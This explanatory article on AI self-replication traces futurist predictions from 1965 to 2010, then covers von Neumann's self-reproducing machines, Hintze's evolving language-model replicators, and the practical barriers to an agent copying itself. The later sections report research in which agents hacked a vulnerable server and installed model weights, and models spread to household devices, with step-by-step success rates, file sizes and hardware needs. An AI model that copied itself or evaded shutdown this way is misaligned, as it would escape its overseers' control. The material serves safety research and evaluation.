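# Self-replicating AI programs: the 2010 prediction and the safety problem

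## What did popular futurism in 2010 predict about self-copying AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system self-replicates when, without human help, it makes a working copy of itself that can run independently. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, and later writers combined it with the idea that machines might one day design their own successors. AI safety researchers now test systems for the ability to copy themselves, partly because switching off one computer does not stop a program that has copied itself to others. In 2010, the subject was still discussed mostly in magazines and science fiction and among a small circle of futurists.

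A compact popular version dates from June of that year: Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness*, a short article by the technology journalist Larry Greenemeier. It formed part of the issue's cover story, Scientific American's *12 Events That Will Change Everything*, for which the editors chose twelve possible events and rated how likely each was to happen by 2050. The economist Robin Hanson (2010), in *Yawn, World Remade*, copied out the ratings on his blog:

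| Rating | Events |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | creation of life; Pacific earthquake |
| Likely | machine self-awareness; cloning of a human; polar meltdown |
| 50–50 | extra dimensions; room-temperature superconductors; deadly pandemic |
| Unlikely | extraterrestrial intelligence; nuclear exchange; asteroid collision |
| Very unlikely | fusion energy |

The ratings were an editorial judgement. In Scientific American's *The Big Dozen* (2010), a podcast about the issue, the news editor Philip Yam said that editors and reporters had discussed the events and more or less agreed on the ratings in light of the reporting. He had expected to rate human cloning as almost certain until he learned how hard it was. The list included machine self-awareness, but the editors gave no odds on whether a self-aware machine would copy itself.

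### The argument, link by link

Greenemeier begins by writing that AI researchers have "no doubt" that machines able to copy themselves, teach themselves and adapt will change the world. He leaves open when this will happen, how far the change will go and what to do about it. He then supports this claim with remarks by several people.

The first step comes from Hod Lipson, an engineer at Cornell University. Lipson says that people want machines to do more and more complex tasks, and that the less designers can foresee, the more a machine must adapt and decide for itself. So machines have to learn, and then get better at learning, and he thinks this leads to consciousness and self-awareness. The support for this step is thin. Greenemeier adds only that complexity seems to be a key part of consciousness, and he grants that neuroscientists still debate the biological basis of consciousness.

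Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, observes that humans can repeatedly overcome their own cognitive limits, whereas other animals seem unable to. Greenemeier applies this idea to machines, arguing that one that understands its own existence and construction can design an improvement to itself. Will Wright, the creator of the Sims computer games, calls this a slippery slope. The improvements would arrive in successive generations, and a generation of machines can pass in a few hours.

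In Wright's summary, self-awareness "leads to self-replication leads to better machines made without humans involved". Self-replication appears only here, as the middle step, and nobody in the article argues for it. Up to this point, the article describes a machine that redesigns itself, which it could do without making a second machine. The word "generations" obscures this difference by implying that each improved machine is a new one. A few hours per generation also fits software much better than hardware, yet Greenemeier discusses computers and robots together and never distinguishes copying a program from building a body.

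Copying does not require self-awareness, the first link in the predicted chain. By 2010, computer worms, programs that spread copies of themselves from computer to computer without a user's help, had been around for decades, and nobody thought they were conscious. Greenemeier uses "self-awareness" to mean both having an inner life and having information about one's own construction. Only the second has any obvious use in making a copy.

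Two people in the article resist the alarm, for different reasons. Bringsjord holds that machines follow the logic of their programming, so a properly programmed machine will not acquire "some supernatural power". He does worry about somebody secretly building enhanced machine intelligence into a weapon, but he thinks responsible use of AI would let people control the future. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil objects to the picture of an alien invasion and expects machines to develop along a path that mirrors human evolution. But like Wright, he expects self-improving machines to pass beyond what people can control or even understand.

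One of Lipson's remarks bears directly on Bringsjord's reassurance. He says that the novelist Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics", fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people, "assume that you program the robot". Once robots program one another, no human is there to put the rules in. Bringsjord could reply that a well-made first machine would pass its rules on to its successors, but nobody in the article discusses this. The answer probably depends on the process, because a machine that copies itself exactly also copies its rules, while one that redesigns itself may not keep them.

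Yam concluded on the podcast that self-awareness would probably come in steps, as machines got better at particular tasks, and that people would see it coming. He also said, however, that machines "can evolve pretty quickly if they're given the opportunity".

### Older versions, and what AI researchers thought

The last link of the chain dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave the resulting upheaval its popular name, the singularity. Good's argument doesn't depend on self-awareness or copying. Wright's chain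 adds self-awareness at the start and copying in the middle.

In 1995 Wired magazine printed interviews by the journalist Charles Platt with two people who predicted that AI would copy itself. Elon University keeps extracts in a database of predictions. Robert Epstein, founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, told Platt that a true AI would "want to replicate itself and protect itself". He expected copies to split off, mutate and spread through the internet. Epstein rejected the comparison with computer viruses, which he thought far too stupid, and instead compared such an AI to an alien intelligence that lands on Earth and announces that it means to stay.

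Epstein also described how the copying would start, which Greenemeier did not. In the account that Elon University preserves, people make the first copies. The creators clone the program to protect it, and its commercial value soon spreads it to many places. Then somebody who gets one of these legitimate clones modifies it slightly, and it starts copying itself. Epstein said that with ten times the bandwidth of the 1995 internet, such a program could easily multiply a millionfold. He did not regard this as a catastrophe, and expected both difficulties and considerable benefits.

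A program moving through a wire is only data. It can act only while running on a computer, which a person can switch off. So he was wrong to argue that nobody could turn the copies off because they would be moving through wires near the speed of light. The main difficulty would be finding all the computers.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined robots that physically copy themselves. In his interview with Platt, also in the database at Elon University, a small "seed colony" of robots goes into space and uses local ores and solar energy to build whatever it needs, including copies of itself. People remain in charge as long as the parent company on Earth exists. Then the company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised. The result is what Moravec called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots turn all the material within reach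 into more machines. They seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can consume the pieces.

By 2000 the copying itself had become the worry. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines share a dangerous "amplifying factor" because they can copy themselves. He argued that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

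Several of these ideas had appeared in the two years before Greenemeier's article. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec expected robots to have human intellectual abilities by 2040. He thought a computer could match the retina's image processing with about 1 billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 100 trillion. A home computer in 2008 managed about 10 billion, or one ten-thousandth of that. Closing the gap takes just over thirteen doublings, which is 20 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months and about 27 if it doubles every two years. This calculation gives a date only for the hardware, and Moravec granted that the step from computing power to mental ability was an assumption.

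Some of the coverage was critical. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special issue, described the belief that intelligent machines would produce smarter offspring in weeks or days. It mocked much of what surrounded that belief, especially the hope of living forever inside a computer, but still predicted a conscious machine, much later than the enthusiasts did. Three years later, Time ran the cover story "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, welcomed as generally favourable coverage of the singularity.

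AI researchers' own views are unusually well documented for 2009, the year before Greenemeier's article. That February, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI at Asilomar in California. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise by itself on the internet. They were more worried about robots that kill autonomously and criminals with access to AI. They did mention self-copying programs, saying that some worms and viruses, which already defied extermination, had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

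In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group on the panel suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Yet the chairs also wrote that it was "not difficult to imagine" future worms that used learning and reasoning, and they recommended work on defences before anybody built one. This forecast, which assumes a malicious human author rather than a conscious machine, comes closest of any from these years to learning software that copies itself.

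Greenemeier's "no doubt" doesn't match the panel's scepticism. Literally, he claimed only that such machines would change the world, which most of the panel might have accepted. But a casual reader would have thought the experts were sure the machines were coming. Selman later recalled in the lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion* that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

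### Hanson's complaint

Hanson objected that the article gave advanced AI too little space. The editors had given it a better than even chance by 2050, he wrote, yet covered it in about 700 words as one of twelve items. If they believed their estimate, they might have devoted the whole issue to the subject, or every future issue. He suggested three explanations: the editors did not really believe the estimate, they did not grasp what it implied, or neither they nor their readers cared much about vast consequences several decades away.

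Hanson reads "likely" as "better than even", which is fair because the magazine's scale had a separate step for 50–50. He is less careful when he treats a rating of self-awareness as a rating of everything that might follow from it. If self-awareness does arrive, and each of three further steps (self-improvement, copying, better machines made without people) then has four chances in five, the chance of all three is about one in two. The editors' doubt about self-awareness lowers the figure further. But his complaint does not depend on a high probability. He seems plainly right that an event that could remake civilisation, even with one chance in ten of happening, would deserve more attention than a room-temperature superconductor.

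Hanson's own post was also brief and added nothing to Greenemeier's account of the mechanics. Neither of them asked whether a self-replicating machine copies its body, its program, or what it has learned, where the copy would run, or who would pay for the hardware and electricity. By Moravec's figures, a mind of human ability would have needed the power of ten thousand home computers of 2008, so a copy could hardly have run unnoticed on somebody's desktop. A reader who commented on Hanson's post partly addressed the question of who would pay. He imagined a human-level AI that runs on $100,000 of hardware a year, and predicted that people would copy the best patent lawyer and the best cancer specialist and sell their services to everyone. He invented the price for the sake of argument, but in his version people have a reason to pay for the copies, and the copying doesn't depend on the machine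 having any desires.

### Terms for the parts of an AI system

The questions that Greenemeier and Hanson did not address are easier to ask today because the systems in dispute have known parts. Most of these systems are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text.

A *model* is the trained part of an AI system, which turns an input into an output. A language model's input is text, which the software first converts into numbers. The model performs a long series of multiplications and additions on these numbers and produces a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

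The model's *weights* are the numbers by which it multiplies its input. They start out more or less random, and training automatically adjusts them in tiny steps to improve the model's guesses about the next word. When training ends, the weights are saved in a file that defines the model. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes.

This changes the argument between Bringsjord and Lipson. Bringsjord assumed that a machine follows the logic of its programming. A language model runs on ordinary programs, but what it has learned is stored in its weights, and an engineer can't write one of Asimov's laws into them as a line of code. Developers instead try to instil rules through further training and written instructions, then test whether the model follows them.

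*Inference* means running a trained model to get output, as opposed to training it. A weights file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of a sufficiently powerful computer, usually one with specialised chips. Every word of output then uses a little computing time and electricity. Training is a large expense that comes before the model is useful, while inference costs money for as long as the model runs. Questions about where a copy would run and who would pay for it are mostly about inference.

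A language model by itself produces only text. To do anything on a computer, it needs a *harness*, the ordinary software that passes it instructions and carries out its actions. For example, if a user asks which files in a folder are the oldest, the harness sends the model the request and a description of the available commands. The model outputs a command to list the files. The harness runs the command and feeds the list back as new input, and the model then outputs either another command or the answer. An *agent* is a model connected to tools in this way so it can act on a computer over many steps. The harness may run on the user's laptop while the model's weights are stored in a data centre on another continent.

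Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access, so customers can send text and receive text back but never get the model itself. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and run such an *open-weight model*. An agent built on one could fetch its own weights from a public website. An agent built on a closed model, whose weights are not published, would first have to obtain them despite the developer's safeguards.

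## What does it mean for learning software to copy itself?

A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a plan of itself, which seems to lead to an endless regress. If the plan is part of the machine, a complete plan must include a drawing of the plan, which must include a smaller drawing, and so on. John von Neumann solved this problem in the late 1940s, and his solution still describes what a program has to do to copy itself.

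### Von Neumann's scheme

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has three components. The builder, A, reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine from the loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it, like a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one. The controller, C, makes A build the machine, then makes B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases that machine.

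Together, A, B and C form a machine D that builds whatever it is given a description of. Von Neumann then gave D a description of D. The combined machine builds another D, copies the description and puts the copy in the new D, which completes the offspring. The regress doesn't start because the description covers D but not itself. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as an object to copy.

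The same trick works in plain English:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this line writes the whole line again. The words in quotation marks are the description, and the person copies them twice, first without the marks as the new line's instruction and then with the marks as its description. Programmers have used this principle to write self-printing programs in many languages. Such a program is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A quine only prints text, so somebody still has to run what it prints.

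Von Neumann regarded the growth of crystals as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and looked for machines that could also pass on mutations, as Taylor and Dorin (2020) recount in *From Idea to Reality*. His scheme allows this because B copies any errors in a description along with the rest of it. An error in the description of D usually ruins the offspring, but a description can also specify an extra device, F, which the machine builds alongside its offspring. An error in that part of the description changes F and leaves the copying intact. Von Neumann also proposed a threshold of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

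Von Neumann completed a detailed design for only one version of his self-reproducing machine, a pattern of about 200,000 squares on a grid. According to Taylor and Dorin, it was first implemented forty years later, in simplified form. Pesavento describes that implementation in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The machine reads its tape in two ways, one of which is plain copying.

Much smaller programs can copy themselves if the system they run in provides more of what they need. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete to reproduce. Ray explains in *The Tierran Ancestor* that he wrote the first program, 80 instructions long, to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except self-replication. It finds where it begins and ends in memory, then copies everything in between. The program serves as its own description because the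 computer both executes and copies it.

Ray made the copying slightly unreliable. According to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), the descendants competed for computer time and for space in a memory of 60,000 instructions. Some lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's. Overnight, programs that could still copy themselves shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22, because shorter programs copy faster.

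### What an AI agent has to copy

In an AI agent, the weights file can serve as von Neumann's description. A computer can load the file to run the model, or copy it byte for byte without interpreting it. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model can't normally read its own weights. But if the harness gives an agent access to the file, the agent can copy it like any other file.

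Copying the weights alone is not enough, because without a harness the copy could only produce text. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a replica as a complete, working combination of weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software a program needs). The agent must set it up on other machines without human supervision. It does not have to copy every part from the original computer. The destination may already have the supporting software, and the agent may be able to download an open-weight model's weights from a public website.

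The agent's written instructions matter too. A customer-service assistant and a programming agent can run on identical weights, so a copy without its instructions may do a different job. Memory is a harder case. Many agents keep notes on their work in ordinary files. A copy missing only a month of notes would have all the original's abilities but no record of what it had been doing. It would still be a working replica, but it couldn't continue any plan that depended on those notes.

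Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, also require the copy to persist and to work in different computing environments. They grade replication from copying a file within one folder up to managing copies across many systems, and grade persistence separately. Requiring persistence is sensible, since a copy that stops running when the original does achieves little. But they told the agents to copy their "code or binary", and each test container had only about one gigabyte of disk space. The weights of the large models they tested could not have fitted, so the agents apparently copied only the software around the model.

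### Four things that are not self-replication

A true copy of an agent keeps running as the same system after somebody switches off the original and the servers it ran on. Four things that people easily confuse with self-replication fail this test.

A developer's servers run many instances of one model, and each new conversation, or each helper that an agent starts, adds to the load. The developer still controls all of them. Zhang and colleagues' experiments resemble this arrangement more than they match their definition. In their load-balancing test, an agent manages an online service and can raise the number of running instances, each of which counts as a replica. The cluster's management software creates the instances on computers already set aside for the service. Some of the agents used closed models, whose weights the experimenters did not have. These tests can show whether an agent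 takes more computing resources than its task needs, but not whether it can move its weights elsewhere.

A malicious prompt can also spread between applications without any model being copied or changed. If a message causes an email assistant to repeat that message in its replies, the text multiplies like a chain letter.

A worm may instead copy only its harness, without any model weights, and send prompts to a model on somebody else's server. All the copies then depend on the same provider, which can cut them off by closing an account. If the worm installed an open-weight model on each computer it reached, each copy could run without the provider.

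Training a successor produces a system with different weights that can keep running after its parent is shut down. The successor may be more capable than its parent, lack some of its abilities, or follow different rules. Developers routinely train successors, with growing help from AI. If an AI system did all of this work itself, it would be reproducing in a sense, though not copying itself.

### Four ways for a language model to reproduce

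Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, asked which forms of reproduction would allow language models to evolve. Evolution by natural selection needs reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how successfully the variants reproduce. He compared these four modes:

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
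|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | All the weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a self-written program | The program's text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model | Replicates and evolves |
| Mutating the weights | The weights, with random changes | Changes that the model's program makes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
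| Teaching a child model | The program's text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Billions of words or word pieces, and days of computing | Text almost exact, knowledge partial |

Hintze relied on other researchers' experiments for copying the weights file. He tested the other three modes, using Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, to write the programs and run the experiments. He also describes a fifth mode, which nobody seems to have tried, in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy further on a body of text that it inherits and varies.

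**Retraining from a program.** In this mode, a tiny model has learned little except one text, its genome. Given a fixed opening phrase, the model writes out the genome. A sealed-off environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs this text as a program. The program builds a new model with random weights and trains it on the same text until it can reproduce it. This is von Neumann's double use, with training in place of construction. The model picks each character at random according to its learned probabilities, so a model that has memorised its genome imperfectly makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

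Hintze followed a 1,791-character genome through three generations, in models with about 1.2 million weights. Each model wrote 20 offspring genomes, and the number of exact copies was 14, 15 and 14 in successive generations. Every error was fatal. In one case, the program saved the new model under a misspelt name, so the box did not find it. Hintze then added comments, which are lines that a computer skips when running a program. A harmless error appeared in a comment, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it. As in von Neumann's scheme, a mutation could survive if it fell outside the copying machinery.

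For the population experiment, Hintze deliberately built a bad copier with roughly 27,000 weights. It learned so slowly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 comment lines containing small sums that set the size of the model and the details of its training. An error in one of these lines could change a setting without breaking the program.

Each generation had 100 places, and each replicator in it could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used some of these for training and one trillion for each offspring, producing as many offspring as the remaining operations allowed. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion operations for training, so it could produce 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. It did not reward accuracy separately, but inaccurate copiers produced many offspring that did not work.

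After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations account for most of the gain. Each deleted a line break, which joined two of the small sums and disabled them. The first mutation made the model slightly wider, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working replicators in the last generation had inherited both mutations. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 working replicators in each of the first three generations after the ancestor's.

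Selection improved language models' ability to copy themselves here, though only in one population of very small models. The outcome depends heavily on the conditions. In an earlier trial, Hintze selected replicators only for speed. A mutant that barely trained its model soon supplied 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

He also followed single lineages, keeping the best child at each step. In one lineage, he rewarded accurate copying that used few resources. The resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Along the way, the model lost its attention layer, the component that relates each word or character to the earlier ones, which made it better at copying itself but worse at modeling language.

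Another lineage carried a 64-letter strategy for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Hintze designed the training so that offspring varied these letters but copied the rest of the genome accurately. Selecting for the game score alone produced a perfect strategy in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one chip. However, the search was just as fast when an ordinary program changed the letters, so the language model did not improve the search.

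Traits decayed when selection didn't act on them. A lineage that carried 100 facts, with no reward for knowing them, had errors in 26 after 300 steps and answered 84 of the questions correctly. This result is relevant to Bringsjord and Lipson's disagreement over whether a machine's rules would survive in its descendants. In an evolving lineage, rules that don't help a system reproduce would probably decay as the facts did, unless something else selected for them.

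Retraining every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried copying the weights and changing a few at random. The model now output both a program that copied and mutated the weights and a strategy for the block game. He ran populations at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half the trials correctly, and working descendants averaged only 57 to 60%. Most random changes that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

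Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped evolving. In each, a mutation turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, which the computer skipped. The replicators then made perfect copies and lost no offspring to fatal errors. Selection also favours accurate copying in organisms, but unlike software, they cannot eliminate mutation altogether. Hintze concludes that a lineage of self-copying models is unlikely to evolve in this way, though he leaves open whether a better design could avoid the problem.

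A real language model can lose knowledge when it reproduces, because its knowledge won't fit into a text it can recite. The tiny models had almost nothing to lose. Hintze took Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion weights, and first trained it to recite a genome, since it was too small to write one. The genome's program made the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a child with random initial weights to match the parent's probabilities for each next *token* (a word or piece of a word).

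With 2 billion tokens, this took three days on a consumer graphics card or about two days on a data-centre chip, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long. By then most of the child's own offspring genomes worked, and many were exact copies. But the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over guessing on seven standard tests. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the parent scores 55%, the child would score about 35%.

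More training would help, but how much is unclear. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, though a straight line fits the data equally well. He estimates that teaching one child with 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that a single consumer graphics card would need roughly four and a half years to produce 100 children. By comparison, a computer can copy the model's weights file of about 1.2 gigabytes exactly in seconds or minutes, so an AI system that only needed another copy of itself would have little reason to teach one.

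Also, no affordable system has yet combined the two abilities that this mode requires. In a separate test, five of nine leading commercial models and two open-weight models wrote a genome that worked for at least two generations. None of the smaller models that Hintze ran on local computers did. The smallest model that succeeded, an open-weight one, had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model that he could only partly copy by teaching.

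### Copying, evolving and improving

These experiments can test two links in the chain that Greenemeier's article set out in 2010, in which self-awareness leads to self-replication and self-replication leads to better machines. Computer worms had already shown that a program can replicate without self-awareness, and the only information about itself that Ray's ancestor program needed was its first and last position in memory. A large language model may explain very well how language models work and still have no access to its own weights. To copy itself, a system needs a description of itself that it can access and a way to duplicate that description.

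The second link skips a step, because an exact copy is no more capable than the original. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin distinguish "standard-replicators", which copy themselves faithfully, from "evo-replicators", which can also evolve. An agent that copies its weights file is a standard-replicator.

Even with mutation, self-copying programs may not become more complex. In early experiments that Taylor and Dorin describe, the mathematician Nils Barricelli let whole numbers copy themselves along a strip of squares and mutate when two landed on the same square. The numbers adapted to their surroundings and stabilised, but never became more complex. Barricelli saw larger structures only after he changed the rules so that each number needed a particular neighbour to reproduce.

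Where evolution works, it improves the traits that selection favors. In Tierra, selection favored short programs, and the copier that needed the fewest resources in Hintze's work discarded part of what made it a language model. Neither result resembles the 2010 prediction of ever more intelligent generations. To get those, somebody would have to select for intelligence or design and train a better model directly. Hintze's teaching experiment suggests that selecting for intelligence would take a lot of resources per generation.

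Copying could still help, because a thousand exact copies of a capable AI researcher might design a better successor sooner than one would. The improvement would come from their research, and a developer could get the same effect by running a thousand sessions on its own servers.

### The objection that no program sustains itself

Some critics would not accept Hintze's models as true self-replicators. He works from a common definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", but sets aside the word "chemical". The definition still requires the system to be self-sustaining, and a language model depends on computers, electricity and software that it did not make. In his experiments, the box ran every program, prompted every model and allocated the computing budget.

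Hintze replies that no organism meets such a strict standard. A virus gets almost all its machinery from its host. Humans need a mate to reproduce and must get some amino acids from food. Von Neumann's machine, too, relied on a supply of ready-made parts and on the rules of its world. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains artificial-life researchers' scale for it, which is based on how much of the copying procedure the replicator itself carries and how much the laws of its world supply.

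This reply rebuts the claim that dependence rules out self-replication, but dependence still leaves the replicator vulnerable. Computers, unlike the laws of chemistry, have owners, who can refuse access or turn off the power. Ray's programs run only on Tierra's simulated computer, in its own machine language. Ars Electronica, the Austrian arts festival, described that computer as "effectively a containment facility". An AI agent that runs on ordinary computers could run on many more machines, provided they have enough memory and suitable chips.

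## What technical and physical barriers stand in the way?

An agent that tries to copy itself has to obtain its weights, move them, find a computer that can run them, and keep running on it. Simple arithmetic is enough to roughly estimate the resources needed for most of these steps, which depend heavily on the size of the model.

### Getting the weights

Most of the strongest models would fail at the first step, because their developers sell access to them but keep the weights.

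Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, met this limit when it tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that closed models could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers gave them an open model's weights to copy instead. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model made by Anthropic, hacked the server and installed another company's model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse.

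To copy itself, a closed model would have to get past its developer's security, or somebody would have to leak the model file. Air and colleagues mention two ways around this. The agent could hand its task to an open model, which would continue with whatever abilities it has. Or the agent could train another model to imitate it, but Hintze's teaching experiment shows that this takes a lot of resources and loses a lot of knowledge, even when the original model is very small.

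Open-weight models don't face this barrier. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent found the weights on its own on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and downloaded them.

### The size of the file

The size of a weights file is the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 13.5 GB, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The Qwen model's 122 billion weights would take 244 GB at 16 bits, but Palisade's agents moved about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight.

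Classic worms were much smaller. Slammer, which infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. The 119 GB file is more than 300 million times as large. It is also about 30,000 times as large as WannaCry, the worm of nearly 4 megabytes that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

Network speeds are given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so 119 GB is 952 gigabits. At one gigabit per second (Gbit/s), a good data-centre or office connection, sending it takes 952 seconds. The table gives the times for several files, assuming that nothing else is using the connection.

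| File | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 27 billion weights at 16 bits (54 GB) | 7 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade used it (119 GB) | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes | 13 hours |
| A very large open-weight model (1,000 GB) | 2 hours 13 minutes | 22 hours | 4.6 days |

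The right-hand column is the realistic one for many homes, because a program spreading from a home computer has to upload its copy, and uploads are usually slower than downloads.

Between well-connected servers, a model's size slows copying more than it prevents it. Each replication in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, including set-up. But Air and colleagues attribute many of the late failures to transfers that ran out of time or agents that ran out of working memory for text.

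### Finding a computer that can run it

To run a copy, a computer needs enough memory for the weights and the text the model is working on, and processors that can run the model at a useful speed. The standard processor for this is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Palisade ran the 122-billion-weight model on two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and its smaller models on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU also with 80 GB.

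Many recent models reduce the arithmetic with a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The "A10B" in the Qwen model's name means that about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights are active for any one token. The next token may need different ones, so the computer still has to store all 122 billion.

Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding one that an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their experiments did not test this search, because the researchers told each agent which machine to attack.

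An agent could also rent a computer. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that make up parts of self-replication. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on the computers and keep access to them. Models have improved since then, but it makes sense that obtaining computing power was easier, because cloud companies design their websites to make renting simple.

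### Small models and large ones

A small model fits on many more machines than a large one, but it is more likely to fail at one of the steps of replication, and any failure ruins the attempt. Air and colleagues count eight steps, from finding the target to getting an answer from the new copy. If the steps are independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each one completes all eight in 43% of attempts. With a 70% chance at each step, it completes them in 6%.

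Anthropic found this pattern in experiments it published in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* adds that among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2 completed it unaided. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on the simulated household devices it was spreading to. It installed a much smaller model on them and kept running elsewhere.

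The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working replica before somebody removes it. That average is the number of attempts a copy makes times its success rate. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts when it did not refuse, so each copy would need at least six attempts. A model that succeeds in a third of attempts would need at least four.

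The trade-off could favour either large or small models, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a large model succeeds in 80% of attempts but only one machine in 10,000 can run it, while a small model succeeds in 1% of attempts and one machine in 50 can run it. Out of 100,000 machines, the large model would take over 8 and the small one 20. But if the small model's success rate fell to zero, it would take over none, however many machines could run it. According to Anthropic, models small enough for cheap household devices still had a success rate of roughly zero in autumn 2026.

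Larger models aren't always more capable, though. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with less than a quarter of the weights, outperformed the 122-billion-weight model in Palisade's tests, succeeding in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

### Speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory. The maximum number of tokens per second is therefore the memory's speed divided by the total size of the active weights. An ordinary desktop computer's main memory might deliver 50 GB per second. If all 27 billion weights of a model are active, at 4 bits each, the computer must read 13.5 GB per token and can't exceed about 3.7 tokens per second. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, has about 25 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so its maximum on the same computer, also at 4 bits, is about 26 tokens per second.

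This design has made old hardware surprisingly useful. A developer who blogs as mdda ran the Gemma model on a 2016 graphics card with 8 GB of memory by leaving most of the weights in the computer's main memory. The model generated about 24.5 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in 41 seconds.

Anthropic ran the same model on much worse hardware, splitting it across 15 off-brand television boxes that cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware gives the combined speed as 0.39 tokens per second, or about 43 minutes for a thousand tokens, which is perhaps two pages of text. Anthropic estimates that at this speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up the software for running a copy on a new device. A smaller model with 9 billion weights would need 28 to 51 hours.

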